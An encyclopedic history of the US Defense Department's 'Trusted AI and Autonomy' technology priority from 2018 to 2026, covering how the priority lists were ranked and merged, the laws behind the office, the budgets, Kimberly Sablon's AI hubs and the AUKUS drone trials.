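# The Pentagon's "Trusted AI and Autonomy" technology priority, 2018 to 2026

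## The 2018 priorities: artificial intelligence and autonomy as separate areas

"Trusted AI and Autonomy" was a research priority of the United States Department of Defense from February 2022 to November 2025. It was one of 14 "critical technology areas" that the department's research and engineering office considered vital to national security. It combined artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, which the office had listed separately since 2018. Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out tasks with little human interaction. The office's *CTO Panel* slides describe the 14 areas as an expansion of the earlier list. MeriTalk reported that in November 2025 the head of the office cut the 14 areas to six, one of which was "applied artificial intelligence".

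### The office and its powers

The Defense Department's chief technology officer heads the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or OUSD(R&E). Congress re-created the under secretary post in section 901 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2017, the annual defense policy law. The department had not had such an under secretary since 1986, according to Griffin (2019), in *FY2020 Science and Technology Posture Hearing*. Section 901 split the office that had handled acquisition, technology and logistics so that one half could develop and test new technology, where mistakes would cost less, before the other half committed to production.

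Michael Griffin, an engineer who had once run the CIA's venture capital company, took the post in February 2018. Two months later, Griffin told senators that the under secretary's authorities "do not include the ability to direct funding" or to direct programs, so the office was "persuasive or advisory in nature", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020). Griffin did not want to run programs from the Pentagon and thought the Army, Navy and Air Force should do that. But Griffin did want control of funding and the authority of a company's vice president for programs, who leaves a manager in charge but can order a change of course.

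In March 2019 Griffin described the job more strongly, as "directing research and development funding priorities across the Department". The two accounts are consistent if the under secretary could say what deserved money but could not move it. One important exception was the agencies inside Griffin's own organization, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with a budget request of $3.5 billion for fiscal year 2020, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, with $1.4 billion. Griffin could presumably steer work in those agencies fairly directly by making a technology a priority, but had to persuade the armed services to follow.

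### From a strategy to a ranked list

The list grew out of the National Defense Strategy that Secretary of Defense James Mattis released in early 2018, which shifted the department's focus from terrorism to competition with China and Russia. The strategy's modernization passage, which Lewik's *modernize key capabilities* reproduces, calls for "sustained, predictable budgets" and begins its list of capabilities with nuclear forces. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the April 2018 hearing, read out the technologies that the strategy describes as changing the character of war. AI and autonomy appeared next to each other among those technologies, but as separate items. Griffin was not involved in the strategy, but he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it "should be our bible".

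Griffin ranked hypersonics above the other priorities, saying in a first public appearance as under secretary, "There has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first", according to DSIAC's *Hypersonics Development a Pentagon Top Technical Priority* (2018). Hypersonic weapons fly at five or more times the speed of sound, and Griffin believed China was close to fielding some that could threaten American carrier groups from thousands of kilometers away.

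Autonomy was not on the Pentagon's list of priorities at first. *Promoting DoD's Culture of Innovation* (Griffin, 2018), a statement to the House Armed Services Committee on 17 April 2018, listed ten modernization efforts, five that Griffin called mission-focused and five technology-focused. The technology-focused group included "machine learning (artificial intelligence)". Neither group included autonomy, although the statement mentions autonomous and unmanned systems among the department's research interests. Three days later Griffin asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, to find worthwhile objectives in ten "priority technology domains" that the department was neglecting. The memo, reprinted in Defense Science Board (2019), lists AI and machine learning sixth and nuclear modernization tenth. The board's final report accordingly has a chapter on machine learning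 and AI but none on autonomy.

On 16 May 2018, Jason Sherman reported in *Griffin's tech 'roadmaps' aim to shape FY-20 POM to deliver game-changing weapons* that Griffin would finish "roadmaps" for ten priority areas within six weeks. The roadmaps were to shape spending in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and produce new weapons within a decade. The usual version of the list comes from *USD(R&E) Top 10 Technology Focus Areas*, a web page by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government. MITRE credits the list to Sherman's report but marks the tenth item, autonomy, with an asterisk because it had updated that line based on the office's "latest direction". Autonomy may therefore not have been on the list in May. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found in *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) that Griffin replaced nuclear modernization with autonomy after the April memo.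 He had done so by 28 March 2019, when he listed ten priorities for a House subcommittee.

| | Memo of April 2018 | MITRE's list, credited to May 2018 | Statement of March 2019 | Office's website, after 5G joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypersonics | Hypersonics | Hypersonics | Artificial intelligence |
| 2 | Directed energy | Directed energy | Directed energy | Biotechnology |
| 3 | Command, control and communications | Command, control and communications | Space | Autonomy |
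| 4 | Space offense and defense | Space offense and defense | Autonomy | Cyber |
| 5 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber | Directed energy |
| 6 | AI and machine learning | AI and machine learning | Quantum science | Networked command, control and communications |
| 7 | Missile defense | Missile defense | Microelectronics | Microelectronics |
| 8 | Quantum science and computing | Quantum science and computing | Biotechnology | Quantum science |
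| 9 | Microelectronics | Microelectronics | AI and machine learning | Hypersonics |
| 10 | Nuclear modernization | Autonomy | Networked command, control and communications | Space |
| 11 | | | | 5G |

The March 2019 statement lists the same items as MITRE's list, except that biotechnology replaces missile defense. Autonomy moved up to fourth and AI down to ninth, but this is weak evidence of a change in priority, because Griffin named the ten items in a single sentence without numbering them and then discussed them in a different order.

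5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, joined the list of priorities between March 2019 and March 2020. In the March 2019 statement, Griffin mentioned it only in the passage on cyber security, as one of the new technologies that give an adversary more ways in. By August it was part of a new set of priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Mike Griffin Says 5G Top New Priority for R&E Shop* (2019). The office then added it to its website as an eleventh item, probably by 11 March 2020. On that date the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, spoke of "11 modernization priorities" at the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2021).

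Officials ranked the technologies differently. Mark Esper put AI first at the July 2019 hearing on his nomination as secretary of defense. By June 2020 Mark Lewis, the office's director for modernization, had moved microelectronics ahead of hypersonics. "We love them all the same", Lewis said in the National Defense Industrial Association's *Pentagon Reshuffles R&D Priorities* (2020), but microelectronics was first "right now". CNAS counted about four amendments to Griffin's list in a little over two years, during which its length varied from 10 to 13 items, and no one in the CNAS chronology put autonomy first.

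CNAS thought this was harmful because long-term research needs stable budgets, which are less likely when the list of priorities changes with each official. It proposed three tiers instead. The top tier would include AI, autonomy and other digital technologies that commercial companies were improving very quickly, and the second would include hypersonics and directed energy. That is close to the reverse of Griffin's order. However, CNAS based its evidence on what leaders said and did not trace whether spending changed accordingly.

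The available budget figures fit Griffin's original ranking fairly well. For fiscal year 2020, the department requested $2.6 billion for hypersonics alone, while the largest AI effort in Griffin's statement, DARPA's AI Next campaign, was worth $2 billion over several years. There was no figure for autonomy. The list of priorities also did not protect research funding as a whole. At the March 2020 hearing, James Langevin, chairman of the House Armed Services subcommittee, complained to witnesses that the new request contained less for science and technology than the year before.

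### How the office ran a priority

Griffin built the organization around the list of priorities. It had two main arms. The one for research and technology oversaw the laboratories and academic research, and the one for advanced capabilities built prototypes of more mature technologies and oversaw developmental testing. Within these arms, each priority was to have an assistant director, whom Griffin described as a department-wide "portfolio manager". The assistant directors' task was to find duplicate programs and unnoticed gaps. They worked with the services and defense agencies and advised the department's leaders on budgets and programs, but did not own the programs themselves.

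Unlike the assistant directors for autonomy and the other areas, the one for AI would report directly to the under secretary and the deputy because of the field's "importance and interdisciplinary nature". Griffin did not name any of the assistant directors in his statement, and five months later, in August 2019, the office was still filling posts. "We will shortly be bringing on board an assistant director for 5G", he said that month, "and similarly for all our other [areas]", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon sets up new 5G shop* (2019).

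Griffin left on 1 July 2020, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, took over (The Washington Times, 2020). In August, Kratsios named microelectronics, 5G, hypersonics and AI among the priorities but did not mention autonomy.

The March 2019 statement also treats the two areas differently. It has a passage on AI and machine learning, in which Griffin describes DARPA's work to make AI "less brittle, more accurate and a more reliable partner" for human operators, but none on autonomy. The omission shows little beyond what Griffin chose to present to that subcommittee. Biotechnology and networked communications were also on the list without a passage, and the department was presumably working on both. There is some evidence of interest in autonomy from the year before. Inside Defense reported that in June 2018 Griffin ordered a Defense Science Board study of "counter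 autonomy", meaning the threat from an enemy's autonomous systems, and asked what advances in AI would mean for such systems.

### Where AI stopped and autonomy began

On its website, the office described AI as something to adopt across the department's processes so that forces could work "more effectively and efficiently". It described autonomy in terms of machines that extend what people can do, with advantages such as persistence, speed and less risk to human life. The aim for autonomy was to combine unmanned systems and mixed teams of people and machines.

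The two areas were harder to separate in technical work. MITRE also summarizes a DARPA call for proposals from small businesses, dated 1 March 2019, with separate entries for AI and autonomy. The AI entry covers better algorithms, data quality, coordination between people and machines, and ways to disrupt an adversary's efforts. The autonomy entry covers teams of autonomous systems, but also "machine perception, reasoning and intelligence", which many researchers would call AI. It also includes trust between people and machines, the theme that later put the word "Trusted" in the merged area's name.

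Griffin's own best example, self-driving military vehicles, also belonged to both AI and autonomy, and the manager of either portfolio could have claimed it. At the April 2018 Senate hearing, Gary Peters, a senator from Michigan, called self-driving cars the "moonshot" for AI and asked about plans for a joint AI center. Griffin predicted that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in combat zones before American streets had self-driving cars. The reasons were that soldiers delivering food, fuel and other supplies had suffered 52 percent of casualties in theater, and that a supply vehicle in a war zone could manage with a fairly simple driving algorithm because it would not have to deal with pedestrians and road signs. Griffin thought this might be "an early win", but admitted that the department did not have the capability yet.

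Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Mattis had committed to creating an AI center across the services, but that nobody had decided who should lead it, where it should be or which projects it should take. The department had 592 projects with some element of AI, from basic research to tools for immediate use in the field, and only some of them belonged in the new center.

By March 2019 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) existed and had a rough division of labor with DARPA, which was part of Griffin's organization. DARPA was to improve the current generation of AI and invent the next, while JAIC was to apply AI that already worked to real problems and spread it through the department. Their roles overlapped, since Griffin also said that DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (the office's link to commercial technology companies) and the rest of the research enterprise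 were working with JAIC on applying and spreading existing AI. JAIC's difficulties came from trying to put AI to use. Representative Michael Waltz, who had just visited JAIC, said at the March 2020 hearing that its "number one concern" was finding people, such as database managers.

### Congress makes the portfolio manager a legal duty

The assistant directors had existed because Griffin wanted them, but in June 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee put forward a bill that would require something similar by law. Section 211 of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), concerned "senior officials for critical technology areas". It became section 217 of the final act, Public Law 116-283, of 1 January 2021, and is now a note in the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally*.

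Section 217 requires the under secretary to identify the technology areas critical to the National Defense Strategy and to designate a senior official to coordinate research and engineering in each. (The office later called these officials principal directors.) Each of them must:

- write and keep updating roadmaps for research, along with strategies for funding and for transition, the passage of a technology from research into purchase or use by the armed forces;
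- assess every year whether the workforce, infrastructure and industrial base can support those roadmaps and the goals of the strategy;
- review the relevant research budgets, including those of the armed forces, and advise the under secretary on whether they match the roadmaps, where the technical risks lie, and which programs duplicate others or lack coordination;
- coordinate the department's work with other agencies, foreign partners and private companies;
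- have the department's intelligence agencies compare American capabilities in the area with those of adversaries.

The acquisition chief of each military department and the director of DARPA must also name officials to work with them.

Much of this put Griffin's system, including the roadmaps, into law, but the reporting requirement went further. By 1 December of each year from 2021 to 2025, the under secretary had to send Congress a report, in a form suitable for public release, describing work in the critical areas that had made significant technical progress, moved into a formal acquisition program, entered operational use or passed to private companies for commercial development. Senators had pressed Griffin in 2018 about the "valley of death" between research and purchasing, where promising technologies tend to get stuck, and they now asked for a yearly account of the technologies that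 made the transition.

The law changed little about money. The senior officials review budgets and give advice, much as the assistant directors did, and section 217 gives them no power to shift funds. It also lets the under secretary choose the technology areas, without specifying any of them or how many there must be, so the office did not need to ask Congress when it merged AI and autonomy in February 2022.

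## The February 2022 memo: one area called Trusted AI and Autonomy

Heidi Shyu, who had long run Army acquisition, became under secretary for research and engineering in 2021 and hoped to shorten the list of priorities. She acknowledged in an interview for Defense One's *Pentagon's Top Science Official Adds to Tech-Breakthrough Wishlist* (2021) that by October she had added to it. Shyu said companies were spending billions of dollars on AI and machine learning and billions more on autonomy, and she wanted to "make sure we converge on trusted AI ML, trusted autonomy".

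Shyu's reason was that the military had to move toward "affordable, attributable, survivable unmanned platforms", which required AI and autonomy it could trust. "Attributable" is probably a slip for "attritable", the Pentagon's word for equipment cheap enough to lose in combat. Her office had already helped to develop one such aircraft, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, according to McQuiston (2021), in *Defense Innovation and Research*.

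The Pentagon used the word "trusted" for AI before Shyu became under secretary. In April 2021 Barbara McQuiston, who was performing the under secretary's duties, told a Senate subcommittee that the department's plans for AI would lead to "trusted AI capability". She described autonomous systems in a separate passage and did not use the word there. Shyu used it for both AI and autonomy. In November 2021 the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, reported that her interests included trusted AI and trusted autonomy "resilient to spoofing". Spoofing is when an enemy sends false signals to mislead a machine.

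AI and autonomy had become one item by 13 January 2022, when Shyu told reporters that "trusted AI and autonomy" was a key priority, according to a Defense Writers Group transcript (2022). She named it first and networks second, because unmanned systems would have to communicate with equipment not designed to work with them. She also said she thought she had "ballooned" the list of priorities.

### The memo and its three groups

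Shyu set out the new list in a six-page memo dated 1 February 2022, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2022). The memo previewed a longer strategy that would rest on three "pillars". Under "mission focus", developers would work on the military's operational problems in constant contact with the people who had them. "Foundation building" meant attracting technical staff and modernizing laboratories and test facilities. The third, "succeed through teamwork", covered cooperation with companies, universities and allies. Under it, Shyu made the point that matters most for AI, that the department must concentrate its own development money on capabilities unique to the military and "quickly adopt the best commercial dual-use technologies".

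She then divided 14 critical technology areas according to how the department should approach them. Four were "seed areas of emerging opportunity", such as quantum science, where the technology was at an early stage. Three were "defense-specific areas", such as hypersonics, where the department had to lead the research itself, according to *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The other seven were "effective adoption areas", which already had a lively commercial sector. Trusted AI and Autonomy was at the top of this group.

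This placement implied that the department should choose among companies' AI products, adapt them and test whether they worked in war. If companies were already spending billions on AI, the Pentagon would gain little by building rival products. Testing them for war is difficult because companies mostly test how a product behaves for ordinary customers, which gives little indication of how a drone will behave when an enemy jams its signals or disguises the objects it has learned to recognize. Defense One drew much the same conclusion from the October interview, that the department could concentrate on understanding what AI tools were doing and how to deploy them safely.

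That was a change of emphasis from April 2021, when McQuiston's three-part plan for AI began with investment in advanced research at DARPA and the Office of Naval Research and ended with faster adoption. The change was probably only partial, since Shyu did not tell either organization to stop such research.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'National Defense Science and Technology' strategy* described the adoption areas as technology "already available in the commercial sector", which goes further than Shyu did. A thriving self-driving car industry does not mean that anyone sells an unmanned submarine fit for combat. Shyu also acknowledged that many technologies could belong to more than one group.

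### The paragraph on AI and autonomy

The memo's paragraph on Trusted AI and Autonomy has six sentences. The first three are definitions:

- AI is the software engineering discipline of extending what applications can do, so that they perform tasks that "currently require human intelligence".
- Machine learning is a subfield of AI in which engineers train software models on example data, simulations or real-world experience instead of programming them directly.
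- Autonomy is the branch of engineering that enables robots to do more "while limiting the need for human interaction".

These definitions describe disciplines, so they do not provide a test for whether a particular system counts as AI or as autonomous. The word "currently" also means that what counts as AI can change, since a task may no longer seem to require human intelligence once software does it routinely.

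Shyu's definition of autonomy covers only robots, which makes it narrower than some that the department already had. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a Georgetown University budget study (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), collects several of the earlier definitions. In 2016, for example, the Defense Science Board described an autonomous system as one that can devise and choose among courses of action based on its understanding of the world. That would include a program that defends a computer network and has no body, which specialists call "autonomy at rest".

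AI and autonomy sound like neighboring fields, one about software and the other about robots, and Shyu did not explain in the memo why they should share an area. The closest she came was to write that "Trusted AI with trusted autonomous systems are imperative to dominate future conflicts". That is a reason to pursue both, but the department could have done so under separate headings, as it had since 2018.

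The paragraph ends with its only commitment, which is that as the technology matures, the department "will focus on evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness". AI assurance means evidence, from testing and analysis, that an AI system will perform as intended in the conditions where it is used. The memo gives no budget, deadline or standard for how much evidence is enough. The commitment also covers only AI, so read literally it would leave out a robot's brakes, radio and conventional steering software, although a failure in any of these could make the robot just as unreliable.

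Shyu did not define "trusted" either, and the word had several meanings in and around her office. One was resilience to spoofing, which is a property of the machine. In the office's Trusted and Assured Microelectronics program, it referred partly to whether a chip had kept its integrity through the supply chain. In research on how people work with machines, trust is an attitude of the operator. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms that make mistakes, even though algorithms generally forecast better than people do. They also cite evidence of people trusting machines too much, especially in complex and risky situations. Calibrated trust matches what a system can do, so an office that wanted it would sometimes have to make operators more suspicious.

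### From 11 priorities to 14 areas

The memo does not show how the new areas relate to the old priorities, but most of the matches are clear from the descriptions.

| Priority before February 2022 | Critical technology area from February 2022 | Group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence; autonomy | Trusted AI and Autonomy | Effective adoption | Merged |
| Networked command, control and communications | Integrated Network Systems-of-Systems | Effective adoption | Renamed |
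| Microelectronics | Microelectronics | Effective adoption | Kept |
| Space | Space Technology | Effective adoption | Kept |
| 5G | Future Generation Wireless Technology (FutureG) | Seed | Renamed and extended |
| Biotechnology | Biotechnology | Seed | Kept |
| Quantum science | Quantum Science | Seed | Kept |
| Directed energy | Directed Energy | Defense-specific | Kept |
| Hypersonics | Hypersonics | Defense-specific | Kept |
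| Cyber | Integrated Sensing and Cyber | Defense-specific | Combined with sensing |
| None | Advanced Materials | Seed | Added |
| None | Renewable Energy Generation and Storage | Effective adoption | Added |
| None | Advanced Computing and Software | Effective adoption | Added |
| None | Human-Machine Interfaces | Effective adoption | Added |

Combining AI and autonomy reduced the 11 old priorities to ten areas, and Shyu added four. GAO counts 11 of the technologies on the new list as earlier priorities, which is correct only if AI and autonomy still count separately.

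Some of the new names reflected real changes. Shyu wanted FutureG to look beyond 5G to 6G and possibly 7G, because a country that develops the technology early can shape the standards. The cyber area changed more. McQuiston had said it covered resilient systems, cyber operations and a skilled workforce, while Shyu's paragraph is almost entirely about sensors that work across cyberspace, electronic warfare, radar and communications. By contrast, the new network area seems much like the old one, and its description includes the phrase "fully networked command, control, and communication".

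Of the memo's other areas, human-machine interfaces mattered most to AI and autonomy, because an operator's trust in a machine depends a good deal on how easily the operator can see the machine's actions and confidence level. Shyu defined the interfaces area as technology for "human-machine teaming and augmented and virtual reality". Teaming had previously been central to autonomy, and McQuiston thought that people and autonomous machines working together would have an advantage neither could achieve alone. In the memo, Shyu joined autonomy to AI but moved teaming to the interfaces area.

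Shyu may not have intended this as a decision about trust. In the October interview she was enthusiastic about 3D operations centers where commanders in different places could plan missions together. The memo's paragraph on interfaces covers that kind of planning and realistic training, and does not mention trust. But the work on trust was now divided between two areas, and she planned to put a different official in charge of each.

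### Whether AI and autonomy belonged together

Machine learning is the main reason to treat AI and autonomy as one area. An unmanned vehicle can use it to identify obstacles, combine data from several sensors and plan a route. If the learned part fails in fog, the vehicle may fail too, and engineers cannot find the fault just by reading the code, because the behavior comes from training. An image classifier that helps an intelligence analyst raises the same difficulty. It makes sense for the same specialists to develop test methods for both, particularly if the department is buying both from companies that don't share their training data. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering later made this connection in *The Importance of AI* (2024), a news release whose full title presents AI assurance as important for "ensuring trust in autonomous systems".

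However, autonomy involves more than AI. The department's specialists described it as drawing on perception, cognition and action. Machine learning helps greatly with the first two, but a ground robot also needs motors, power and control software that keeps it steady on a slope. Engineers have older and more established ways of testing these than of testing machine learning.

Much military AI does not control vehicles. McQuiston reported that the department was testing AI for predictive maintenance and business operations, and expected to use it for intelligence analysis and planning. These uses need different evidence than unmanned craft do. A mechanic can inspect an engine part before acting on a forecast that it will fail, but an unmanned vehicle may act before anyone can check its decision.

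For the Georgetown study, Konaev and colleagues looked at how research money was spread across the two fields before the merger. They searched the fiscal year 2020 budget documents of the armed services and DARPA for keywords related to autonomy or AI. The documents divided basic, applied and advanced research into 2,312 small components, of which they classified 789 as autonomy and 287 as AI. Both groups included the same 198 components, which made up 69 percent of the AI components but only a quarter of the autonomy components.

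Spending followed the same pattern. More than two-thirds of the money for AI research was also for autonomy, while less than a third of the money for autonomy was also for AI. All of the Air Force's AI money was also for autonomy, compared with 48 percent of the Army's. The component figures add up to about $15.5 billion for autonomy and $5.9 billion for AI in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, with the overlap counted in both totals. The study's highest estimates, which also include whole programs and projects, are about $23.4 billion for autonomy and $11.6 billion for AI.

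By these numbers, an autonomy portfolio could have included most AI research, while an AI portfolio would have left out most autonomy research. That makes it awkward that, in the memo, Shyu put AI first in the name and promised assurance only for AI.

The keywords probably made the overlap look larger than it was, though. The autonomy list included "algorithm" and "predictive", which could appear in almost any description of AI research, and the AI list included "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous system". A speech translation project could therefore count as autonomy because its description mentioned an algorithm. Konaev and colleagues also suspected that some managers had put AI terms into descriptions of programs that involved little AI, and advised readers to treat the figures mainly as a sign of priorities.

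The study also found little explicit attention to trust. The word appeared in only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (about 4 percent). This count surely understates the relevant work, since DARPA had programs on explainable AI, assured autonomy and protecting AI from deception, all of which bear on whether people can rely on a system. But when Konaev and colleagues read the program descriptions, they found that most did not mention safety or security features such as robustness and reliability. The experts they consulted, including some in the department, largely agreed there was a gap.

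Konaev and colleagues recommended that the department consider making trust a consistent theme in AI and autonomy research on collaboration between people and machines. Sixteen months later Shyu put "Trusted" in the merged area's name, although there is no evidence that she took the idea from the study. Konaev told FedScoop in February 2022 that the new list showed a desire to move toward a battlefield where AI-enabled machines work alongside troops. The study also recommended that the department be clearer about how much it spent on each field and how far the two overlapped. The merger may have made this harder, since the office could now report a single spending figure for both.

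### The strategy of 2023

Shyu gave no date in the memo for the full strategy, Defense News noted, but a spokesperson told FedScoop to expect it in late spring or early summer 2022. Congress had required such a strategy since 2018. On 27 December 2021, five weeks before the memo, Congress replaced the original requirement with a permanent one, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The law requires the department to state its priorities, goals and investments in science and technology, and to link them to the staff, test facilities, partnerships and funding they need.

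The department released the unclassified version on 9 May 2023, about a year later than the spokesperson had predicted, according to Thomas (2023), in *Technology Strategies Stake Out Policies to Bolster US Position*. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Science & Technology Strategy 2023* (2023) mentions AI and autonomy only twice, both times in a list of the critical technology areas. It does not define the merged area, give a plan or budget for it, or discuss AI assurance. The list in the main text also omits space technology, so it has only 13 areas.

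The memo's three pillars had become three "lines of effort": focusing on the joint mission, fielding capabilities "at speed and scale", and securing the foundations for research. Parts of them bear on AI indirectly, through promises about emerging technology in general. The department promised to prepare its laboratories and ranges for the "new ways of testing that emerging technologies will require", and machine learning is an obvious example of such a technology. It also promised repeated experiments with prototypes, in which user feedback would reveal problems early.

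The strategy also states that no critical technology is a "stand-alone capability". This is a fair reason to combine AI with autonomy, but it applies equally to combining either with networks, microelectronics or human-machine interfaces, which all remained separate.

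## What was done under the label, 2022 to 2025

The 2023 strategy had no plan for AI and autonomy. The closest to one came from Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for Trusted AI and Autonomy, who held one of the posts that section 217 required and had previously guided science and technology work at Army Futures Command. By November 2022 she had described a plan to connect the military's AI laboratories in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon forms new AI hubs for R&D teams to share data* (2022).

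Sablon was one of 11 principal directors under Maynard Holliday, the deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies. Holliday oversaw their roadmaps, according to OUSD(R&E)'s *Critical Technologies*. In July 2023 the department abolished the deputy chief technology officer's job and gave Holliday the duties of a new assistant secretary of defense for critical technologies, Military Times reported. Congress had approved three such posts in Shyu's office.

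The change gave Sablon a more senior superior, but there is no sign that it gave her programs to run. The new organization was also slow to fill its posts. In May 2024, *Critical Technologies* (Holliday 2024) included a chart showing that Holliday was still only performing the duties of his post and that both deputy posts below him were vacant.

### Money and the department's other AI work

For fiscal year 2025 the department requested $4.9 billion for trusted AI and autonomy, out of $17.2 billion for science and technology, MeriTalk reported. It requested less for space ($4.3 billion) and for integrated sensing and cyber ($1.9 billion).

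The $4.9 billion was what the armed services and agencies together planned to spend on research that officials classed under the label, since Department of Defense slides present the $17.2 billion as a total for the whole department. Sablon could review that spending and give advice, but it was not her budget. Her own office does not seem to have a public budget total. The sum most clearly tied to her program is about $20 million for a center on trust, which was meant to last more than one fiscal year and is roughly 0.4 percent of the $4.9 billion.

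The $4.9 billion also covers only the earlier stages of research, and the services were spending heavily on aircraft closer to production. GovCIO's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reports that the Air Force wanted $5.8 billion over five years for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2025 the Air Force requested another $789 million for the program, according to Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025). By then the Air Force Research Laboratory had flown an F-16 and an XQ-58A Valkyrie under AI control. DARPA continued to run its own AI research.

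The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed JAIC in 2022 and stayed outside Shyu's organization throughout her tenure, was mainly responsible for putting AI into use. It funded "AI Battle Labs" at the American military commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, where developers and users would test tools together, according to 310th Space Wing's *DoD to establish AI Battle Labs in EUCOM, INDOPACOM*. Roughly, DARPA and the services built the technology, the CDAO spread it, and Sablon worked on shared research tools and test methods. The CDAO was also responsible for testing AI, so the division between its work and Sablon's was unclear.

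Small companies encountered the label through the department's research grants. OUSD(R&E)'s *Critical Technology Areas*, a guide for applicants, reprints the memo's definition of Trusted AI and Autonomy. But each service or agency wrote grant topics to suit its own missions, and the guide says only that topics "generally align" with the 14 areas. It also lists further areas, such as combat casualty care, for topics that do not fit. Since the definition describes AI as useful for "nearly all systems and operations", many software topics could have gone under the label unchanged. The label was probably used more to sort topics than to choose them.

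### The AI hubs and Sablon's three aims

Sablon's first concern was waste. She told DefenseScoop that each military laboratory was building its own AI models, data sets and software tools, with "very little to no reuse across the laboratories", even though computing power and storage were scarce. Common standards for testing autonomous systems were also lacking. Her answer was a set of "AI hubs", shared online infrastructure where laboratories could exchange data and test models in the same simulations.

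There were three hubs at first. One was for images, such as infrared and lidar (laser scanning), and another was for signals, such as sonar and radio. The third, for modeling and reasoning, would combine information from both to generate possible courses of action for commanders. Sharing might help with sonar, for example, because a model that recognizes underwater sounds needs many correctly labeled recordings, and several teams in different services were doing this separately. With common labeling tools and a common test, they could reuse one another's recordings and compare their models.

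Work on the hubs began in late fiscal year 2022, and Sablon expected to be "well on our way" by the following spring. Her next detailed account is in the slides for a keynote talk, OUSD(R&E)'s *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*. They are undated and still carry the name of the deputy chief technology officer's office, but they were most likely for a workshop in Washington on 27 September 2023, where SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2023* (2023) lists Sablon as a keynote speaker. (SERC is the Systems Engineering Research Center, a research network.)

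By then, a year after the start, there were five hubs, all still pilots. They covered electro-optical and infrared images, sonar, signals intelligence, modeling and reasoning, and maneuver. Sablon planned to add radar, lidar and other kinds of data "as funding allows", so money for growth was not secure.

The slides divide the program into three aims. "Robust AI" meant systems that work in unfamiliar conditions and resist an enemy's attempts to fool them. One slide on such attacks shows the labels "rifle" and "SpeedLimit65", presumably wrong answers that image classifiers produced after researchers slightly altered an object. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is harder to notice because the model may behave normally until it receives the altered case.

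"Scaling AI" was about fighting when communications are poor. Commercial AI often sends data to a large data center and waits for an answer, but a drone whose radio is jammed cannot do that. Sablon wanted models to run on the vehicle itself and keep learning there. In federated learning, one of the techniques she proposed, each machine trains on its own data and shares only the changes to its model, which takes much less bandwidth than sending all its recorded video. Other software would choose a model for each machine based on its mission and surroundings.

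"Human-centered AI and autonomy" was about soldiers' and other operators' trust in the technology. Sablon therefore also took up human-machine teaming, although it formally belonged to another principal director's area.

Three working groups with members from across the department covered seeing through camouflage and decoys, decision-making by networks of machines, and continuous "red-teaming", in which testers attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. Sablon wanted red-teaming to continue after deployment, which makes sense for machine learning because an enemy who studies a fielded system can invent tricks that nobody tried in testing.

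In August 2024 Sablon returned to these themes at an industry conference. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering reported her talk under a headline about AI assurance, the subject of the memo's one commitment. Sablon said systems had to be "robust against adversarial manipulation and deception" and able to work in jungles as well as cities. She expected deception to be as much a part of autonomous warfare as of earlier warfare. These are good descriptions of what assurance would have to show, but the release does not mention any standard of evidence or any system that had met one.

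The practical development was AI Passport, software that lets organizations with different tools share data sets, models and test results. OUSD(R&E)'s *Cognitive Autonomy*, a set of slides by Sablon, explains that each participant describes its models and data in a common format so that others can find and use them. The Air Force Research Laboratory hosted the download, and two experimental installations were running, one of them open to international partners. People could use AI Passport, whereas the hubs seem to have offered nothing usable in 2022. But Sablon was still asking companies to try it and send feedback, and the slides do not give the number of users.

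### Trials with Britain and Australia

Sablon's office also took part in AI trials under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The first was at Upavon Airfield in England in April 2023. The three countries exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained some of them in flight, according to AuManufacturing's *Defence AI autonomous system trial the first under AUKUS*. Retraining in flight is useful if, for example, a drone encounters a type of vehicle that was not in its model's training data.

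The second trial, in South Australia in late 2023, was closest to the "trusted" part of the label. It tested whether robotic vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected in a contested environment (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles*, 2024). The UK government said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors.

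The next trial took place during Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise. Drones from all three countries flew in the same airspace, and an AI team retrained the drones' models and loaded them back onto the aircraft. A human operator used the drones to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* refers to "significant improvements" since Upavon but gives no figures for accuracy or speed. It says the technology will go onto national platforms "once proven".

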